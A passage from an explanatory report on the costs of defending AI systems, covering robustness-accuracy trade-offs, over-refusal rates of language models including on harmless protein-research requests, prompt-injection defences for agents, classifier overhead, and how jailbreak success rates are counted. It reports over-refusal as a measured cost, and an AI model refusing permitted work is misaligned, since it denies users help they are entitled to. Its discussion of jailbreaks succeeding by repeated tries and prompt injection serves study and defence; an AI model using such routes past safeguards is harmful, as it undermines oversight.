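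The reference accuracies also come from different papers that used different training methods, so part of any gap may be due to training rather than protection.

### The price of each extra step

A cleaner way to measure the cost is to train one architecture several times and change only the protection. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, did this with a network called WideResNet-28-10. They trained it without attacks and then with attacks of four different sizes. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

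| Budget of the attacks used in training | Final accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.37% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 94.67% | 14.12% |
| 2/255 | 93.22% | 28.29% |
| 4/255 | 90.91% | 39.79% |
| 8/255 | 86.40% | 45.09% |

The test attack was 20 steps of projected gradient descent, which is weaker than AutoAttack, so the right-hand column may be somewhat too high.

Full protection lowers final accuracy by 9 points, and most of that loss comes from gaining the last few points of robustness. Training at 1/255 lowers accuracy by 0.7 points and adds 14 points of robustness, while going from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers accuracy by 4.5 points and adds only 5.3 points of robustness. An owner who expects small attacks can therefore easily give up more accuracy than necessary. Under attacks of 2/255, the network trained at that budget gets 81.91% right, while the one trained at 8/255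 gets 78.13%.

The number of classes also matters. On CIFAR-100, full protection lowered the same architecture's accuracy from 78.38% to 60.24%, and robust accuracy reached only 22.95%.

Hou and Liu also built a single network that takes the threat level as an additional input. It scored 94.56% on ordinary pictures, nearly matching the best separate network, and 46.63% under attack at 8/255, beating all the separate networks. But the owner has to set the threat level without knowing in advance whether an attack is coming or how strong it will be.

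### Is the loss unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Each input has a label, plus or minus, and two kinds of feature. One strong feature matches the label's sign with probability p, say 95%. The many weak features are almost pure noise, but each is slightly correlated with the label.

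Suppose 10,000 weak features are each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an average of +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label. One feature alone predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the weak features, because together they predict the label better than the strong one does.

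An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 turns an average of +0.03 into −0.03. The weak features now point to the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature, with a value of +1 or −1, hardly changes.

No classifier can avoid this tradeoff. Suppose an input labelled plus has a correct strong feature. After the attack, its strong feature still indicates plus, but its weak features indicate minus. An honest input labelled minus looks statistically the same if its strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so whenever it answers "plus", it gets the attacked input right and the honest one wrong.

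A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can afford to be wrong on 1% of honest inputs. Honest inputs with a misleading strong feature make up 5% of the total, so the classifier can follow the strong feature on at most one fifth of them. It then also follows the strong feature on at most one fifth of the attacked inputs that look the same. Those make up 95% of attacked inputs, and 95% × 1/5 = 19%. In general, if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ:

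robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

With 96% clean accuracy, the cap on robust accuracy rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both clean and robust accuracy. Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% therefore raises the best possible robust accuracy from 19% to 95%. More training data would not help, because the cap holds even for a classifier that knows exactly how the inputs are generated.

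The proof is correct, but it assumes the attacker can make the classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this holds for real pictures. If every cat picture is at least 2r from every dog picture, and the attacker can move a picture by less than r, then an altered cat picture is still less than r from a cat and more than r from every dog. A classifier that picks the nearer class is always right, so its robust and clean accuracy are both 100%.

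In CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training pictures with different labels was 0.212, or about 54/255. For a budget of 8/255, a distance of 16/255 is enough for the argument to hold. Three other datasets also passed the test, two of them after a few duplicates and badly labelled pictures were removed. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that the classes of Tiny ImageNet are also separate, but it measured distances between features computed by trained networks, so its result is weak evidence that the classes are far enough apart for a budget set in pixels.

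Yang and colleagues show that a perfect classifier exists for these collections, but not that anyone can find it from the training pictures. Building their classifier requires having the whole of each class in advance, including the pictures it will later have to classify. Tsipras and colleagues had already argued that even where a perfect classifier exists, the high accuracy of today's networks may depend on fragile features that robust training takes away.

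Protection still lowered the accuracy of the networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. An unprotected network scored 93.81%, while an adversarially trained one scored 83.51%, and 43.51% under attack. The protected network got about 93% right under attack on its own training pictures, so it had enough capacity to be robust, but most of that robustness did not carry over to new pictures. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped somewhat. Combined with TRADES, it raised accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% and left accuracy on unaltered pictures almost unchanged. On handwritten digits, the best of the protected networks lost no accuracy. It scored 99.59% on unaltered digits, against 99.51% for the unprotected network, and 98.73% under attack.

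Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that part of the lost accuracy comes from the goal used in adversarial training. Suppose the true probability that a blurry picture shows a cat is 90%, and the probability for a slightly altered version is 70%. The usual goal is 90% for both, so training penalises a network that correctly gives 70% for the altered version. Pang and colleagues instead compare the network's answer on the altered picture with the true probability for that picture. Because the true probabilities are unknown, they use a loss that approximates this new goal.

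With a WideResNet-28-10 and a million generated training pictures, this raised final accuracy by 2.6 points, from 85.97% to 88.61%, without reducing accuracy under AutoAttack, which went from 60.73% to 61.04%. However, Pang and colleagues accept that an "empirical trade-off still exists" and attribute it to limited training data.

It is less clear whether more data will remove the loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that when training pictures were scarce, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy by serving as practice on harder examples. As they added data, the unprotected network improved faster and overtook the protected one.

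Later work has reduced the loss further. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) looked at training pictures that a network classifies correctly but gets wrong after an attack of only 0.8/255. Using weaker attacks on these pictures during training improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. A method based on this finding balanced the two better than 14 earlier methods. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

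The evidence favours Yang and colleagues on the main question. Nobody has shown that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable on real photographs at the usual budgets, and better training has repeatedly recovered some of it. On ImageNet, the average final accuracy of protected networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. But an owner can only choose among existing networks, and nearly all of those protected against ℓ∞ attacks on photographs still lose several points of accuracy.

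### Refused requests and unfinished tasks

For a language model, the most visible loss of this kind is the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers call it over-refusal and measure it as

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests sent

The result depends on what counts as a refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each reply with a list of standard refusals. The language model Mistral-7B refused 1.33% of 913 harmless prompts by this test, and a system with an added safety mechanism refused 1.86%, a difference of about five prompts. The test could miss a reply that politely changes the subject. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has another model sort the replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal.

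The choice of prompts matters even more. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pools 5,914 harmless prompts from public tests of refusal, many of which resemble dangerous requests. Six recent models refused these numbers of them:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 354 | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 394 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 568 | 9.6% |
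| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 774 | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,025 | 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,403 | 23.7% |

Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Both kinds of figure can be accurate, because few ordinary users ask anything that resembles a dangerous request. An owner needs the rate on ordinary traffic to estimate how often the system will refuse honest users overall, and the rate on difficult prompts to see which users will be affected.

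The table counts only refusals that the model wrote itself, so it also leaves out requests blocked by filters. A provider's filter can stop a request before the model answers, and a second filter can remove the finished reply. Either way the user gets no answer, just as when the model refuses.

Refusals can badly affect biologists, depending on the model they use. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein research. The requests come in sets of three that describe the same kind of task but name different proteins: a harmless human one, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A third of the requests were harmless, so the model with the highest rate must have refused more than 80% of the harmless ones.

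The total refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. Weidener and colleagues also use Youden's J, which subtracts the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on hazardous ones. A model that refuses 80% of hazardous requests and 5% of harmless ones scores 0.75, while one that refuses 95% of both scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of the models tested, 0.787, but ranked seventh by total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting hazardous requests, which suggests that the additional requests it refused were harmless.

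A refusal does more harm when a model is working through a long task, because one refusal can stop the whole job. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of steps, independently of one another, and any refusal stops the job, a 20-step job finishes about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

An agent is a model that uses tools such as email or a bank account on a user's behalf. Its closest equivalent of final accuracy is the share of tasks it completes correctly when nobody attacks it. The usual attack is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a hotel review. *StepGuard* (2026) explains that AgentDojo, a widely used test environment, measures both how often the attacker succeeds and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes. A newer environment, AgentDyn, includes harmless instructions from third parties that the agent needs to follow,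 so a defence that blocks every instruction in outside data will make the agent fail some legitimate tasks.

Such losses are common. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, and most of the defences either made the agent considerably worse at its tasks or failed to stop attacks.

Owners should also measure task completion during attacks, since an attack can disrupt the user's work even when the agent has no defense. All five attacks in *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) lowered task completion. But this figure doesn't measure safety, because an agent can finish the user's task and also carry out the attacker's instructions.

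### When protection pays

The owner now has a gain on attacked inputs and a loss on honest ones, and needs to know which is larger in total. The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) gives a simple rule. Let q be the share of inputs that attackers have altered. The benefit is the improvement in accuracy on those inputs, and the cost is the loss of accuracy on the rest. The overall change is

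q × benefit − (1 − q) × cost

so protection pays when

benefit > (1 − q)/q × cost

Take the best unprotected CIFAR-10 network, with 99.5% clean accuracy, and assume that it gets 0% right under attack. Nobody reports testing that particular network, but Hou and Liu and Yang and colleagues both measured 0.00% for ordinary unprotected ones. The leaderboard's record holder gets 93.6% and 75.28%. The cost is 5.9 points and the benefit 75.28 points, so the break-even share is

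q = cost ÷ (cost + benefit) = 5.9 ÷ 81.18 ≈ 7.3%

For 10,000 pictures, the expected numbers of correct answers are:

| Share attacked | Unprotected network | Protected network |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9,751 | 9,323 |
| 7.3% | 9,224 | 9,226 |
| 20% | 7,960 | 8,994 |

Few systems face attacks on as many as one input in fourteen. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which passes far more ordinary street signs than altered ones. They warn that designers may give up on robustness altogether if it lowers accuracy on ordinary signs.

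The break-even share, like the accuracy loss, depends on which unprotected network is the reference. If the owner would otherwise use a typical matched network with 96% clean accuracy, the loss falls to 2.4 points and the break-even share to 3.1%. Compared with the best unprotected network, the ImageNet record holder doesn't break even until the share reaches 16.4%, again assuming the unprotected network has 0% accuracy under attack.

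The rule can also help an owner decide how much protection to use. In Hou and Liu's results for CIFAR-10, the first step, from no protection to training at 1/255, is worthwhile if attackers alter more than 4.7% of inputs. The last step, from 4/255 to 8/255, is worthwhile only if they alter more than 46%. An owner who compared only no protection and full protection would find a break-even share of 16.6% and miss the options in between, which reduce accuracy less for honest users.

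The same rule applies to agents. Imagine a filter that lowers an agent's task completion from 90% to 60% when nobody attacks. Even if every attacked task fails without the filter, and attacks don't lower the filtered agent's completion rate at all, attackers would have to target more than a third of tasks before the filter increased the number completed.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they usually aren't. If an error caused by an attacker does w times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes

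q = cost ÷ (cost + w × benefit)

With w = 100, the benefit of the record CIFAR-10 network outweighs its loss of accuracy once attackers alter about 0.08% of inputs, or one in 1,300. For the same reason, an owner may accept a filter that annoys honest users if it stops a very rare but disastrous request. Harm also varies between attacks. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) points out that a fraudster may gain far more from getting a $2,000 payment past a detector than from a $200 one.

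The rule also treats q as fixed, but attackers respond to protection. If the record network deterred every attacker, the break-even share, measured before protection, would fall only from 7.3% to 5.9%, because honest users would still lose just as much accuracy. If attackers switched to a method outside the budget and lowered accuracy under attack to 20%, the break-even share would rise to almost 23%. The Software Engineering Institute notes that q may be unknown and that a system may face many kinds of attack, and suggests repeating the calculation over a range of probabilities.

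### Two baselines and the trouble with a single score

Some defences are not worth having at any value of q. Kireev and colleagues identify them using two baselines. A useful defence must be more robust than the clean baseline, which is a model without any defence. It must also be more accurate than the robust baseline, which is a model that the attacker cannot affect because it ignores every feature the attacker can change.

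They applied the idea to tables of data, where an attacker can change some entries but not others. In a collection of about 600,000 card payments, for example, their attacker could change the type of card, the email domain and the type of device. The models had these accuracies:

| Task | Clean baseline | Robust baseline | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
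| Detecting payment fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting loan defaults | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For Twitter bots, ignoring the changeable features lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and stops the attack completely, so another defence could hardly do better. For payment fraud, ignoring the three changeable features lowers accuracy by 7 points. Adversarial training against an attacker with a large budget lowered it by even more, so the model's owner would have done better to delete those features. On loan defaults, one version of adversarial training failed the other test, because attackers made more profit from the protected model than from the unprotected one.

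The robust baseline is much weaker for pictures because the attacker can change every pixel. A classifier that ignores the pixels and always answers "cat" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures, with or without an attack. The equivalent language model refuses every request.

These trivial systems also show the danger of combining accuracy and robustness into one number. The Software Engineering Institute defines robustness as performance under attack divided by performance without one. If performance means accuracy, the classifier that always answers "cat" scores 1.0, while the record CIFAR-10 network scores 0.80 (75.28/93.6).

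An average of clean and robust accuracy avoids that result, but it equals the expected accuracy only when attackers alter exactly half of all inputs. The record network averages 84.4% and the best unprotected one 49.8%, yet the unprotected network makes fewer mistakes whenever attackers alter less than 7.3% of inputs.

*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) treats robustness and accuracy as separate objectives, whether or not they conflict. Bunzel reports the loss of accuracy alongside robust accuracy and does not combine them, because any single score hides information. An owner who knows roughly how often attacks happen and how much harm they do can combine the two numbers for that system. No published ranking can do this for every owner, because owners with different values of q and w will rank the same networks differently.

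## The cost of defence in computing, delay and labour

An owner pays for some parts of a defence once, such as training the protected system, testing it and the staff time for both. Other costs recur for as long as the system runs: extra computation and energy for each query, a longer wait for the user, and memory. If the one-off cost is F and the extra cost per query is c, then over n queries

total cost = F + c × n

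Suppose one defence costs $100,000 to train and nothing extra per query, while another costs $10,000 to set up and a tenth of a cent per query. The second is cheaper for the first 90 million queries ($90,000 ÷ $0.001). A system that answers 10,000 queries a day takes almost 25 years to reach that number, but one that answers 10 million a day takes nine days.

### Why adversarial training costs about ten times as much

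In ordinary training, a network first classifies a picture, which is called a forward pass. A backward pass then works through the layers in reverse to find how each weight affected the loss, and the training program adjusts the weights. Adversarial training has to attack the picture before it can do this. Each step of the attack needs its own forward and backward pass, to find how each pixel affects the loss. An attack of k steps therefore needs k pairs of passes, and the update needs one more:

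cost of adversarial training ÷ cost of ordinary training ≈ k + 1

Most work on CIFAR-10 uses ten steps, so training costs about eleven times as much as usual.

A more detailed count gives a slightly lower figure. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the attack doesn't require calculating how the weights affect the loss, so its backward passes take less computation. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, an ordinary training step takes 3 and an attack step takes 2. Ten attack steps and an update take 23 units, or 7.7 times as much as an ordinary step. TRADES, which also compares the network's outputs on the original and altered pictures, brings the total to 27 units, or nine times as much.

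Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, put one full training run of a large network with TRADES, an adversarial training method, at more than 16 days on four graphics processors. Without the attacks generated during training, it would have taken about two days.

Researchers looked early on for versions of adversarial training that needed less computation. Training on the single-step fast gradient sign method only doubles the computation of ordinary training. In 2019 and 2020, "free" adversarial training reduced computation by reusing gradients, and "fast" adversarial training did so by starting a single step from a random point. But a network trained on single-step attacks can learn to resist them and still fail against attacks with more steps, and ten steps remained the common choice for the most robust networks.

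Testing a defence also takes computing power. The record CIFAR-10 network withstands AutoAttack on 7,528 of 10,000 pictures. Square Attack uses its full 5,000 queries on each of those 7,528, so this attack alone requires the network to classify altered pictures about 38 million times.

### The price of another point of robustness

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with different sizes, losses, attack lengths and amounts of data, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of computation. Robust accuracy grew as computation to the power 0.01, and electricity use grew as computation to the power 0.95. Ten times the computation would raise robust accuracy from 60% to about 61.4% and use about nine times the electricity. The 0.01 is rounded, so the true gain could be between 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points.

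That curve describes the training methods the team used, which included at most a million computer-generated pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used up to 300 million and got much further. They also fitted a more detailed formula, which separates the size of the network from the amount of data. With pictures from the best image generator they tried, it comes to

loss ≈ 6.69/N^0.24 + 7.53/D^0.23 + 0.56

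where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. Robust accuracy is then about 125.75 − 74.96 × loss, in percent. Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million pictures. The formula gives a loss of 0.694 and a robust accuracy of 73.7%, and the network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The match is a little flattering, because the formula predicts accuracy under a slightly weaker attack.

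Training that network took about 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. This is about a twenty-eighth of what Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for Llama 7B, a language model, although the network only sorts tiny pictures into ten classes. The formula also shows how much computation further gains would need if the owner divided it in the best way between a larger network and more data:

| Gain in robust accuracy | Total training computation, compared with that network |
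|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.5 times |
| 2 points | 7 times |
| 3 points | 21 times |
| 5 points | about 370 times |

Each further point takes more computing than the last because the 0.56 in the formula is constant. Robust accuracy would level off near 84% with these pictures and near 90% with perfect generated ones. Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy on the attacked pictures at roughly 90% too. They estimate that a model would need 10³⁰ operations to reach 90%, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

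Better methods have brought progress with less computation than scaling. The current record of 75.28% came from adding the MeanSparse step to a trained network. By the formula, gaining the same 1.6 points through scale alone would have taken more than four times the computation.

Faster hardware doesn't solve the problem either. In *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) found that newer processors shortened training, but their monetary cost and power use grew much faster than accuracy did.

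Adversarial training adds no computation to each query if the network stays the same size. But the most robust networks tend to be large. A forward pass through WideResNet-70-16, a popular choice for high scores, takes 77.6 billion operations, while the smaller WideResNet-28-10 needs 10.5 billion. An owner who switches to the larger network for its robustness needs about seven times as much computation to classify each picture.

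The owner can avoid some of this by training a smaller network with more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a network half the most efficient size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation. The extra training is well worthwhile for a busy service, because a smaller network needs less computation to answer each query.

### Many passes for one answer

Randomised smoothing requires a separate forward pass for each noisy copy of a picture, so a single query that uses 1,000 copies requires 1,000 passes.

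The owner can use fewer copies, but this weakens the guarantee. Suppose the classifier labels every copy correctly and the owner wants 99.9% confidence. With 100 copies, the owner can conclude only that the true share of correct labels is at least 93.3%, because a lower share would produce 100 correct labels in a row less than once in 1,000 tries. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the certified radius can't exceed 0.75. The limit rises to 1.23 with 1,000 copies and to 1.60 with 10,000. Each of these increases takes ten times as much computation on every query.

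Extra passes don't always add a proportional delay, because a graphics processor can run many copies of a network at once. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) gives unusually full figures for a defence that uses extra passes to protect against tampering with a network's stored weights. The defence shuffles parts of the network with a secret key, stores the weights in an error-correcting code, and averages five passes with slightly different noise in the weights. If the answer is still uncertain, it runs 25 more passes and takes a vote.

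The report covers accuracy, model size and three measures of delay. The median delay is the one that half of all queries exceed, and the 90th percentile is the one that only a tenth exceed. The worst case assumes that every query needs the 25 extra passes. These are three of the networks they tested:

| Network and pictures | Size before and after | Median delay | 90th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
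| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 1.94 → 0.57 MB | 1.29 → 1.29 ms | 1.67 → 1.74 ms | 4.84 ms |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 58.92 → 17.33 MB | 2.85 → 3.00 ms | 3.76 → 4.03 ms | 11.04 ms |
| VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 60.48 → 17.78 MB | 10.80 → 11.56 ms | 14.21 → 15.48 ms | 41.85 ms |

Slow queries matter most when one task needs many queries. If a task takes 20 queries, the chance that at least one is in the slowest tenth is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The worst case also matters because an attacker may be able to cause it. About 10% of ordinary pictures triggered the extra passes, but one attack raised the share to 35.5%.

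The figures are complete enough that a reader can also see where they make the defence look better than it is. The protected networks are 70% smaller mainly because they store each weight in 8 bits, which any owner could do without a defence. A plain 8-bit copy of VGG16 would take about 14.7 MB, so the protection makes the network about 18% larger than it would be with 8-bit storage alone.

The unchanged median for ResNet32 has a similar explanation. The compact network took 1.20 ms without the repeated passes, which added 7.5% and cancelled the time saved by compact storage. The passes also multiply the computation by more than five, even if an otherwise idle processor hides most of the delay. The delay would probably be greater on a busy server.

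### Screening a language model

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used two smaller models to guard a larger one. One read the user's prompt and the other read the reply as it was generated. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 23.7% overhead, which is an estimate of cost and doesn't show how much longer users waited. The team calculated it by counting the tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in 1,000 real exchanges and applying the company's public prices.

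The average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average reply 607. At the time, the guarded model cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and the model behind the classifiers cost $0.80 per million read. For a million exchanges, that gives

guarded model: 19,323 × $3 + 607 × $15 ≈ $67,100

classifiers: (19,323 + 607) × $0.80 ≈ $15,900

The ratio is 23.8%, almost exactly the published figure. Nearly all of the overhead comes from reading long prompts a second time. If the prompt and the reply had 500 tokens each, the same classifiers would add only about 9%. The overhead would therefore be well below the published figure for an owner whose users write short questions.

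Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if one attack drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Computation (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 |
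| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Reading the prompt and reply together caught more attacks but took 50% more computing. The third design reduced computing by sending every exchange through a classifier a third of the size and passing only about 10% to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of computing per exchange, the average is 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43 units. Newer models and more efficient software also helped, and the updated larger classifier needed a third as much computing even without the first stage.

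The fourth design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already calculates while writing its reply. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed 5.5% of real traffic to the larger classifier, which accounts for nearly all the remaining computation.

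The team's headline figure, a fortyfold reduction in computation, compares the last design with the second, which used the most. The last design uses about 3.5% as much computation as the first generation, a 29-fold reduction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a new overhead of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. This is close to the 0.8% obtained by applying the 29-fold reduction to the first generation's 23.7% overhead, but the overheads were measured on different guarded models, and a classifier of fixed size adds a smaller percentage to the computation of a larger model.

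The saving also depends on most traffic looking harmless to the probe. If the probe sent every exchange on for further checking, the system would need about 18 times as much computing, roughly 64 on the scale in the table. That would still be less than the first generation needed.

### Testers, staff and later releases

Human testing of the 2025 system took an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and paid out $95,000. This averages only about $20 an hour because most of the money went to people who found something. The payout doesn't cover the work of the staff who built the test system and reviewed 113 reports, or of the paper's more than 40 authors.

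The testers also attacked a different system from the one with the 23.7% overhead. Theirs was a prototype that had larger classifiers and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The team tested the version with 23.7% overhead only with automated attacks, so the paper doesn't show that this version can withstand thousands of hours of human attack. The 2026 paper avoids this problem because its low overhead, low refusal rate and 1,736 hours of human testing all belong to the same design.

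Cunningham and colleagues needed nearly 1.7 million attack queries to compare their four designs. A probe works only with the model whose internal numbers it learned to read, so every new model needs a new probe and new tests. A company that releases models often will repeat this supposedly one-off work several times a year.

Safety work can also delay a release. Measures of computation don't include the cost of this delay, which could easily be the largest cost. If a new model would earn an extra $5 million a week, a four-week delay costs $20 million.

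### Why papers seldom report cost

Debenedetti and colleagues reviewed the main robustness benchmarks, including RobustBench, and found that none took into account the computing needed for training. Work on model theft has a similar gap. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that the leading defences, which slightly alter a model's confidence scores to mislead a thief, were presented without measurements of the delay they cause. Their own defence answers 37 times faster than the rival methods. This comparison helps an owner choose between defences, but the owner also needs to know how much slower the model runs with the defence than without it.

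One likely reason for the gap is that cost is harder to state than accuracy. It depends on hardware, the price of electricity and the length of users' prompts, so a figure from one laboratory may not hold in another. Few researchers record their working hours. A leaderboard that ranks only accuracy also gives its entrants no reason to measure anything else.

As a result, a higher score can reflect a larger budget rather than a better method. Before 2024, a network with 267 million weights had a leading CIFAR-10 result of 70.69%, which a modified architecture later raised to 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training computation as the 70.69% network, but spent it on a smaller network and more training images. Their network reached 71.59% with 79 million weights. This was more than twice the gain from the modified architecture, and each query took less than a third of the computation.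 A ranking by accuracy alone would show only the half-point difference between the two newer networks.

Scores are also less certain when training takes a lot of computing, because few teams have the resources to repeat a long run. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a network with a published robust accuracy of 63.58%. They followed the published description and code as closely as they could, but their version reached 59.92%. They gave no confidence intervals for their results because repeating the runs would have taken too much computing. The 3.7-point difference is larger than the gap between many neighbouring entries on the leaderboard.

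## Attack success rate and what it counts

The number that attackers report most often is the attack success rate, or ASR. In its simplest form it is

attack success rate = targets on which the attack succeeds ÷ targets attacked

For an image classifier, a target is a test picture, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered picture a wrong label. The tester must decide how to count pictures that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 45 of those 90. The ASR is 50% if only the 90 count as targets, but 55% if all 100 do and the ten existing errors count as successes.

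For a language model, a target is usually a request that the model should refuse. The attacker may get several tries at each request, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether a reply counts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual definition for n requests, up to K replies to each and a judge J:

ASR = (number of requests for which J accepts at least one of up to K replies) ÷ n

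The same attack on the same model can therefore have many success rates, depending on the requests, on K and on J. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that published comparisons of success rates often ignore these differences and so don't support the conclusions people draw from them. It compares this mistake to preferring a new drug because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

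### One try or 392

An ASR defined this way measures the share of the attacker's goals that were achieved, not the share of attempts that succeeded. If an attacker tries ten times to achieve each of ten goals and succeeds once on each of five, the ASR is 50%, even though only 5 of the 100 attempts worked.

A one-shot score allows one reply per request. A best-of-K score counts a request as a success if any of K replies succeeds. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, then all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

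chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1%, the chance is 1% for one try, 63% for 100 tries and 98% for 392.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model from Meta, and 0.31 for an established rival. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that 0.89 was in effect a best-of-392 score. The model produced eight replies to each request at each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. The rival attack got a single reply per request, so the two numbers don't show which attack is stronger. A fairer test would have given the rival 392 tries as well, which was possible because it had produced 500 versions of each request during its search.

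Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 replies to each request at every setting. The one-shot score stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's replies are). The best-of-49 score rose steeply as the temperature increased.

Suppose that at a low temperature a model always answers two of ten harmful requests and never answers the other eight. Its one-shot and best-of-49 scores are both 20%. At a high temperature, it might answer each of the ten on 20% of tries. Its one-shot score is still 20%, but its best-of-49 score is almost 100%.

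Any attack therefore needs to beat sending the plain request many times. An earlier study compared 17 attacks, with about 50 tries each, against a baseline of one plain try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries too, at a very high temperature, on the older model Llama 2 7B Chat, and the success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little, but most of the attacks had no clear advantage over repetition.

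Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature when they sent 50 plain requests to the same model. With one reply to each request, no judge counted any successes. With 100 replies to each, a judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests, while a stricter judge counted a success on 25. One of the researchers read the replies and, without fixed criteria, put the figure at roughly 42%. Even by the lowest of these estimates, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request again.

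The number of tries can also change which of two attacks looks better. On another small model, Nguyen and colleagues measured a 32% success rate for an attack allowed one reply per request and 64% for an attack allowed up to 25. When they allowed both at most five replies, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. They also cut the second attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

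An attacker who can choose among several attacks gains in the same way. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried 37 attacks on three models and graded the replies from 0 to 1. No single attack averaged more than 0.74 on any model. Choosing the best attack for each request, after seeing all the results, gave averages between 0.95 and 0.99.

### The judge's mistakes

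Checking whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded only requires comparing two labels. Deciding whether several paragraphs of text give real help with a crime is much harder, and testers with thousands of replies usually leave the decision to software. The simplest programs search for refusal phrases and count every reply without one as a successful attack. Others are language models, either trained for the task or given written criteria.

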